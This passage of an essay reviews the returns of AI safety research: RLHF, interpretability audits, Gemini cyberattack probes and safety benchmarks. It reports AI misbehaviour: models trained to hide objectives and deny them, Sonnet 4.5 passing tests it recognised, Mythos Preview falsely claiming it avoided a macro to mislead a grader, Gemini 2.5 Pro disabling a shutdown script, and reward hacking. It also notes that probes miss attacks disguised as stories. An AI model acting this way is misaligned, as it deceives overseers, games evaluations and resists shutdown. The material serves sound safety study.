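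Later researchers made such experiments cheaper by replacing the people with another reward model, whose judgments they treat as correct. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies this design to methods that train a language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. A "golden" reward model provides the preferences and evaluates the trained models, and the posts come from the same Reddit dataset that Stiennon and colleagues used. The dataset and set-up were therefore still useful five years later, even for studying methods meant to make reward models unnecessary. But a golden reward model has its own faults, so a method that scores well against it might not produce results that people prefer.

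Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, depends less on the tool. Researchers can test whether training on approval causes sycophancy by comparing models trained that way with others, without examining a reward model. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF hasn't fixed sycophancy and can make it worse. They also note that models have this tendency before RLHF, and that nobody had established how much of it RLHF causes.

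A critic could reply that studying the faults of RLHF counts as a return on safety research only if those faults matter outside RLHF. Otherwise, researchers are just studying a problem they created. Christiano answers that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures he worries about, in which a system misleads or overpowers the people overseeing it. This seems right for reward hacking, since any system that pursues an imperfect measure can go wrong in the same way. The argument is weaker for faults specific to particular raters or datasets.

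### Limits that better data won't fix

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could largely fix, and fundamental ones, which would need a method other than RLHF. They admit that the line between the two is blurred. One tractable problem is that raters may not see everything that matters. In one case, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it.

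Better cameras would have helped there, but some mistakes persist even when people have all the information. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They classify this problem as fundamental and expect it to be worse when the system is better at the task than its human judge.

The other fundamental problem with human judgement is that reward models learn what people approve of, which isn't always what is good. A confident wrong answer may get a better rating than a hesitant right one. If people can be misled, training on their approval encourages misleading answers, however many comparisons researchers collect.

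The survey fairly records the method's weaknesses in 2023, but it doesn't refute the indirect defence. Christiano expected such problems from the start, which is why he wanted to move on to amplification. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as both a practical way to train products and a basic technique for studying alignment, and they direct their criticism at the first use. If RLHF fails on work that is hard to judge, its value to safety depends more on whether it helps researchers build a method that succeeds at it.

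### What happened when rewards became checkable?

Since 2023, developers have found a way round the reward model for some of the most valuable tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a piece of software passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective, which has almost the same form as the one for RLHF:

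maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β *D*(π, π₀), where *r*(*x*, *y*) is 0 or 1

*D* measures how much the trained model differs from the starting one. It equals the average of the logarithm in the earlier formula. Developers have kept the penalty and replaced the learned score with a pass-or-fail score.

Developers have good reasons to score answers with a program instead of a reward model where they can. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that doing so removes a component that the model being trained could game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas a reward model is a second network that developers have to run. A checkable reward can still be the wrong one, since software can pass every test without doing what its user wanted,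 but it leaves fewer accidental loopholes than a reward model's estimate of human preferences.

The guide also acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked, so learned rewards are still useful despite their drawbacks. Developers have also changed the reward model most for this kind of task. Many now use a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good response, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 3 points for recommending a doctor and 2 for explaining the likely cause. A response that does only the first would get a reward of 3/5, or 0.6.

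*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable" and argues that training tolerates errors by the judge. Its experiments compare the judge used in training with a better "golden" judge, much as the earlier studies compared two reward models. It doesn't identify which errors lead to which results, and errors that a model can learn to exploit are likely to matter more than random ones.

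*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the clearest account of the change by a leading developer. It reports that the company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the company has replaced the conventional reward model with a generative one, which reasons in words about a response against a rubric before scoring it. The same network writes and judges the responses, and DeepSeek trains it to do both. The company says this gives very robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations.

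That is a developer describing its own product, and one company's choice doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Training a network on its own judgements also raises concerns. Shan and Shao warn that when researchers update a system and its criteria together, the two can reinforce each other's mistakes, and the criteria can drift from what people intended.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) still uses human preferences, but to train a model that writes a new rubric for each research question rather than a network that produces a score directly. In tests with the same report-writing system, these rubrics gave better results than either general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

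The 2017 reward model looks less central now than it did when Casper and colleagues wrote. Safety researchers who study current training increasingly need to understand automatic checks, rubrics and AI judges. They can still reuse the drift penalty, the experiments on over-optimisation and the practice of learning from comparisons, but expertise in fitting a single score to human choices may be less useful than it was.

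### Does it help when people can't judge the answer?

Reward modelling has transferred well between ordinary tasks. The same basic method worked on robots, games, summaries and customers' requests, and reward models trained on some people's choices predicted other people's choices nearly as well. InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English.

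None of this required people to judge work that was beyond them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that improving current systems doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They hoped RLHF would become a building block for methods that do, so progress on those methods is the best test of whether reward modelling helped later safety work.

That progress came later than Christiano expected. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he expected debate and related ways of breaking up a task to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was off by about two orders of magnitude, which implies something like 670 billion parameters instead of Curie's roughly 6.7 billion. A model that size would be nearly four times as large as the largest GPT-3.

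*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and Curie 8.7%, while two smaller models managed about 1%. This small experiment shows why size might matter so much, since a method in which AI systems explain, criticise or divide up work is of little use with a model that rarely acts on a simple correction. Basic RLHF didn't require this ability and was already useful at 1.3 billion parameters.

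Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against the value of his early work is that the next methods may not have been able to work until models were much larger. If so, researchers could have spent the intervening years on approaches suited to small models and adopted RLHF later, when others would probably have developed it anyway. The parts were reusable, as he had claimed, but having them early didn't let anyone build the more ambitious methods early.

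Model size may no longer be the obstacle. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, although it uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so a direct comparison with GPT-3 is rough. But a reward model only applies more widely a judgement that a person or another system can already make. When an answer is too difficult for people to assess, debate and recursive reward modelling have to provide the missing judgement, and researchers can't use a better way of learning from comparisons to find out whether the winner of a debate was right.

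## Did interpretability produce tools that safety work relies on?

Interpretability offers evidence about a system even when people can't judge its answers. Wentworth exempted interpretability from his criticism of work on present-day systems, so it is a likely source of tools that would still matter on harder problems.

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had used interpretability tools in pre-release safety tests of at least three models. Google had put probes, among the simplest of these tools, on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent a great deal of effort, did badly in several tests of usefulness.

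### What each tool takes in and gives out

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Interpretability tools read these numbers or change them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. To build one that recognises harmful requests, researchers run the model on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and fit a list of weights, *w*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores a prompt of *n* tokens by averaging over all of them:

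score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the activation at the first token, and *w*·*x*₁ is the sum of the numbers in *x*₁, each multiplied by its matching weight. The probe flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. This takes very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway.

A steering vector changes the activations. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply, and subtract one activation from the other to get a vector *v*. While the model answers some other prompt, they replace each activation *x* with

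*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

and see how its answer changes. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation and gives out a short list of features. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with almost every *a* equal to zero

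Researchers work out what an autoencoder's feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, one feature might be active on recipes that contain chocolate. An autoencoder might turn up a concept nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only detect what somebody trained it to detect. But the weighted sum of the autoencoder's features only approximates the model's activation, so the features leave out some of what the model computed.

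Circuit tracing estimates how much different features contributed to a particular output and shows the result in a diagram called an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked the model to find a sum using a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the question. It influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which the tool's output had activated. The model had apparently worked out the sum before it called the tool.

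Interpretability researchers share much of their software. TransformerLens is an open-source library for recording and altering the activations of language models. Neuronpedia is a website where people can try some of the tools without running a model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

These tools could be especially valuable in an alignment audit, which investigates a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, because a model with a hidden goal may behave well whenever anyone tests it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit in which one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and four teams tried to identify it.

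The objective was to please reward models. The first group made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing the errors and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim in addition to the specific behaviours. The group also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

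After some open-ended investigation, each team received one of the model's odd behaviours and had to explain it and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's training data. The others all found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the list or ask the model for it.

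The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It prompted the model with a line about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the autoencoder features that became active, and found one connected with reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the same documents just as well by using the same phrase in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. This weakened the initial impression that the team had found a way to extract knowledge that a model was concealing.

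The autoencoder was better than a search of the training data at explaining a particular behaviour. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette only found more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the omelette recipe concerned reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, especially since a real model might not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

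Its warning was sensible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents audit the same model using an autoencoder trained only on general text. The autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual quirks but none for the idea that reward models make errors. In an earlier project that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the incriminating documents and failed with one trained without them. An auditor may therefore need to already have the incriminating data to build an autoencoder that points to it.

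### A disappointing year at DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and published negative results in March 2025. That December, the team looked back on this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped that autoencoders would make any activation readable, which would have made much of the field's work easier.

One team expected a probe built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but in testing it generally didn't. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

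The team blames its slow progress partly on measuring success by how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team says it learned little in its first six months about whether the approach would work, and much more once it tried autoencoders on tasks.

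The team gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards, but still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. For example, they revealed that a model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks they do better by collecting examples of it.

### Fifty-six models

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each one into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This produced 14 ×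 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated every combination of model and set-up 16 times, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

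With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools were all "black-box" tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user, raised success to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes a message that a user might send, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, which forces the model to start its answer with chosen words, raised it to 51.6%.

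In each case, another AI system wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the responses together. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than chat.

User sampling came from Anthropic's auditing game. The model had been trained to conceal its objective when speaking as an assistant, but researchers noticed that it concealed it less reliably when writing the user's side of the conversation. Later safety researchers used the technique, but it isn't an interpretability tool.

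Internal tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped mainly on the easier models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On them, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone, 46.9% on average with an internal tool, and 86.6% with text completion using automatically written prompts. On models that had received the stronger training, internal tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average. On the hardest models, which had received the stronger training and learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

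Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they sometimes made a large difference. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

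These results could overstate or understate how well internal tools work. A behaviour instilled by brief, targeted training may leave clearer traces in the activations than one that develops gradually. However, the autoencoders were made for the original Llama model, so they may have missed changes caused by the new training. The main results also all come from one base model.

### Why didn't accurate tools help the investigator?

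Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked an AI judge, which already knew the hidden behaviour, whether the output contained good evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The gap arises partly because it is easier to connect a clue to a behaviour you already know about than to infer the behaviour from the clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once. The agent had to come up with the idea itself, and it asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of setting a problem that might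 expose the cheating.

The agent also used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, it never tried it. When it could set the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Some tools hurt the agent's performance by giving it false leads. A steering vector meant to make models more honest often made them falsely admit to misbehaviour, and cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. When the agent had summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing software, it relied on them too much and missed behaviours that it usually found by chatting.

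A tool's accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that safety research has gained anything. A tool that looks useless may also prove useful later, as text completion did once somebody automated the writing of prompts. Internal tools might likewise improve with better packaging or a more capable investigator. But Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable work into filtering the output of the autoencoders and activation oracles, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why those tools did worse.

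### What changed in real audits?

AI companies publish a system card with a new model to report its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards are the clearest evidence that interpretability tools have entered ordinary safety work. Steering mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of prompts to make a steering vector for test awareness, then subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 has sections on inhibiting the model's awareness of tests and on probing for it.

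This is strong evidence that safety work has relied on an interpretability tool. Without it, Anthropic would have had a reassuring result that meant little, and it is hard to write more realistic tests for a model that is good at spotting tests. The 8% figure isn't a clean measurement, because steering removed only part of the awareness and might have affected behaviour in other ways. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also notes that autoencoders did no better than the steering vector here, although people had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

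By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools for its alignment assessment. It also used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One takes in an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The other reads only *z* and tries to reconstruct *h*. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error small:

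error = ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

The second model couldn't reconstruct the activation from an explanation that contained nothing about it. This formula doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so researchers first train the two models on summaries of text. The fully trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The tool helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training questions into English and left the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

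Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model was instructed not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The model gave no reason for the line in its written output, but explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whatever was grading the task.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs, on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, that Claude recognised it was being tested. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations that users had made available for training. Anthropic also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game, where other interpretability tools had failed to uncover the model's hidden objective. AI auditors without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool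 and in less than 3% without it.

The explanations are also often wrong in detail. They may quote phrases that aren't in the text, which a reader can check against the original, but claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and then try to confirm them with another method. For the rigged sum, they used circuit tracing, which depends on autoencoder features, so those features were still useful. The new tool takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript, let alone on everything a model writes during training.

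In these audits, people started with something odd that a model had done and wanted ideas about the cause. The investigator in AuditBench also had to find the odd behavior, with a fixed budget and no colleagues. This may be why internal tools look more useful in Anthropic's accounts than in its benchmark, though a company is also more likely to publish cases where a tool worked.

### Probes on Gemini

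Probes have become part of a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, had earlier defended safety research for its indirect returns.

Having another language model check every request might double a company's costs, and a probe is far cheaper. But simple linear probes mostly failed on very long prompts, missing 99% of the attacks that researchers had hidden in large amounts of code.

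A probe that averages scores across tokens can miss harmful content in a long prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmless token scores −1, each harmful one scores 9, and the threshold is 0. A prompt of 100 tokens that contains 20 harmful ones has an average of (20 × 9 − 80)/100 = 1, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 100,000, the average is about −1, and the probe does not flag it.

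Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms, because one of a million harmless tokens may score highly by chance. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that takes a weighted average of the scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though they had trained it only on short prompts.

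The selected probe had an error of 2.64% across all the tests, weighted to penalize false alarms on ordinary requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had an error of 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Attackers who disguise their requests can still get past it. On prompts that another AI system had rewritten as stories to hide the attack, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

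Google deployed probes based on this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses, so safety work does use the tool. Interpretability deserves less credit for the idea, because linear probes date from 2016 and taking the highest score over short stretches of text was already a standard technique for classifying documents. The team's contribution was to find out why probes failed on real traffic and fix them, which is the kind of practical expertise Christiano hoped safety researchers would acquire.

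The probes detect people misusing a model, whereas Wentworth worries about a superintelligent system plotting against its developers. Researchers could train the probes on thousands of labelled examples, but nobody has a comparable set of examples of such plotting.

### Whatever works

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the DeepMind team's branch of the field, set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it gave this up as its main aim. It was disappointed by how little such work, including its own, had achieved. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated settings. Meanwhile, those models had begun to do things worth investigating for their own sake, such as recognising when they were being tested and cheating on tasks.

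The team now picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then looks for a "proxy task" on present-day models that gives measurable feedback on progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

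Google DeepMind says that much of what interpretability researchers have learned carries over to this broader work. They have practice in working with a model's activations, studying one behaviour until they can explain it, and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. It expects several of their tools to remain useful, including steering, probes as monitors that need little compute, and autoencoders for unexpected discoveries.

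A team isn't the best judge of its own skills, and this one admits that careful hypothesis testing is not unique to interpretability. Researchers with another background could have solved the shutdown puzzle, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini probes required people comfortable working with activations. The team had also invested heavily in autoencoders and moved on within about a year. That is useful evidence, because the defence of indirect returns depends on people being willing to leave a method that isn't working.

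### Does chasing results abandon understanding?

Critics of the pragmatic approach reply that learning how a model works is different from improving a score. A method can reduce deception on some test without showing anyone what happens inside the model, or reveal something important about the model without beating a simple prompt. If researchers have to compete with black-box methods on every task, they take on the extra burden of working with activations but can continue only when the score improves. On this view, they would do better to commit to either understanding models or improving results.

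Critics can point to natural language autoencoders, which use one network that nobody fully understands to describe another. A reader can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation, and the explanation might describe reasoning that never took place. Anthropic's checks with other methods reduce this risk, but the explanation still isn't an account of the mechanism.

The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding, as Anthropic's auditing game did, because nobody could win it without discovering why the model behaved as it did. A claim about a mechanism can also lead to a prediction. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team accepts that researchers can optimise too hard for a task, citing a lie detector that scores well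 by catching only models that openly say they are about to lie.

Lindsey's team, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, puts less weight on tasks. It began by asking what would happen if it steered the model towards treating a test as real, and explored from there. Targeting the misalignment rate would not have made sense, because the team would have learned nothing about the model's normal behaviour from a vector designed to increase misalignment. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a discovery at the end but not particularly helpful before then. The DeepMind team thinks this approach suits a group with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and recommends that most others set themselves a time limit.

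People who still want full reverse-engineering are betting that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. They also have reason to distrust proxy tasks, because a task can only test for failures somebody has thought of, and the streetlight critic worries about a system that recognises its tests and passes them. Someone who could read a network's algorithm wouldn't have to trust its behaviour. Such knowledge would also come closer to meeting Wentworth's standard that work should stay relevant after unpredictable changes. A probe falls well short of that standard because its weights are fitted to one model's activations.

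Reverse-engineering networks faces serious obstacles. Networks represent many concepts in overlapping patterns, and autoencoders still make reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part was doing. The DeepMind team accepts that time and money might overcome these obstacles and isn't asking anyone to stop, but it wants people to judge ambitious projects by their results on tasks, like any other research.

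That is a hard standard to meet for work that may be of little use until it is nearly complete. But the team's experience with autoencoders in 2024 suggests that working without a standard is risky. If Wentworth is right about how much time interpretability needs, full reverse-engineering may not be ready in time even if it is the best approach to the hard problem.

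## What became of the safety environments, benchmarks and testing software?

RLHF and interpretability are the best-remembered products of safety research, so they may make tools look like a more reliable return than they are. Safety researchers have also released many test environments and question sets, hoping others would use them to measure progress. Three of these, AI Safety Gridworlds, Safety Gym and TruthfulQA, are old enough to follow over several years. These three were fairly prominent, so the average release probably did worse than they did.

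### A boat that goes nowhere

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games for reinforcement learning agents, played on boards no larger than 10 by 10 squares. The games illustrate eight safety problems, including side effects, resistance to being switched off, and a supervisor who isn't always watching. Each game has a reward that the agent sees and tries to increase, and a hidden score for what the designers want, which differs from the reward in some games.

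In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a small track. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point per move. An agent that steps back and forth over one arrow gains 3 points and loses 2 every two moves, for a total of 50 points in a 100-move episode. It could earn no more by racing properly, but its hidden score, which measures progress round the track, stays near zero.

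Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained two standard agents on the games. Both went back and forth in the boat race. In another game, instead of watering dry tomato plants, both put a bucket over their heads so that they couldn't see them. The failures were expected, because nobody had designed these algorithms to cope with such problems.

Other researchers used the games. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) used one in which the agent must cross an island without falling into the water, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed the games among the field's benchmarks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented them to language models as text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They wanted a cheap way to study reward hacking, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out why it happens.

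In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into the old back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese model, completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the loop reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, compared with 24.1 for the Qwen model, so it seems to have got stuck more than it cheated. The Qwen model also did very well on the hidden score in the off-switch game, but only because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an object to pick up.

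When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the Gridworlds games, the visible reward rose but the hidden score didn't improve. The models found a strategy that worked fairly well and stopped exploring. So Gridworlds is still useful for experiments nine years on, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Robots with an accident limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) concentrated on one problem, how an agent can learn by trial and error without making costly mistakes along the way. A simulated robot, such as a small car, has to reach a goal without driving into hazards. The software records a cost for each accident separately from the reward, so researchers can set the agent a constrained problem:

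maximise the average total reward, subject to average total cost ≤ *d*

The number *d* is the accident limit. An agent that exceeds it can't make up for that by reaching more goals.

OpenAI has archived Safety Gym's code and doesn't expect to update it, according to SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai*. The last change listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates from April 2023. By then a group at Peking University was working on a replacement. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this replacement, which also keeps reward and cost separate. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five of its tasks to test a new training method, and the developer of a similar package archived that package and directed users to Safety-Gymnasium.

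Safety Gym's replacement still received an update in February 2025, though according to its instructions it didn't support Python 3.11, a version of the programming language released in 2022. Its users were mostly people training simulated robots, and it is of little use for studying whether a chatbot will deceive people.

### A quiz that got easier

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

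Larger models generally did worse. Lin and colleagues thought this was because they were better at imitating human text, including its mistakes, and suggested that changing how models are trained was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them bigger. They had also tailored the test to GPT-3 by discarding draft questions that it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write another 380.

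The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025), the most capable models often score highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human level. Even models trained only to predict text now seem to improve with size.

The multiple-choice version, which many researchers prefer because it is easy to mark, had another fault. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. For example, if one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, so they probably hadn't been relying on such rules.

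The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier given six features of style, but not the question, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed, which suggests that the clues hadn't distorted comparisons between them much.

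TruthfulQA still had a public leaderboard in 2026. The benchmark was interesting in 2021 because it measured a fault that got worse as models grew. It no longer measures this, but it can still distinguish between weaker models.

### How many safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. If they did, a company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who had wanted to draw far more machine learning researchers into safety, co-wrote the paper.

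They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then combined them:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard method, chooses the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

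They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In all the results below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

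| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for experiments on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
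| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, and small choices, such as the choice of metric, could decide whether a benchmark did. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it claims to be 70% sure. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was only 20.1% when calibration was measured by average calibration error, but 95.5% when it was measured by the Brier score, a popular alternative that also rewards being right.

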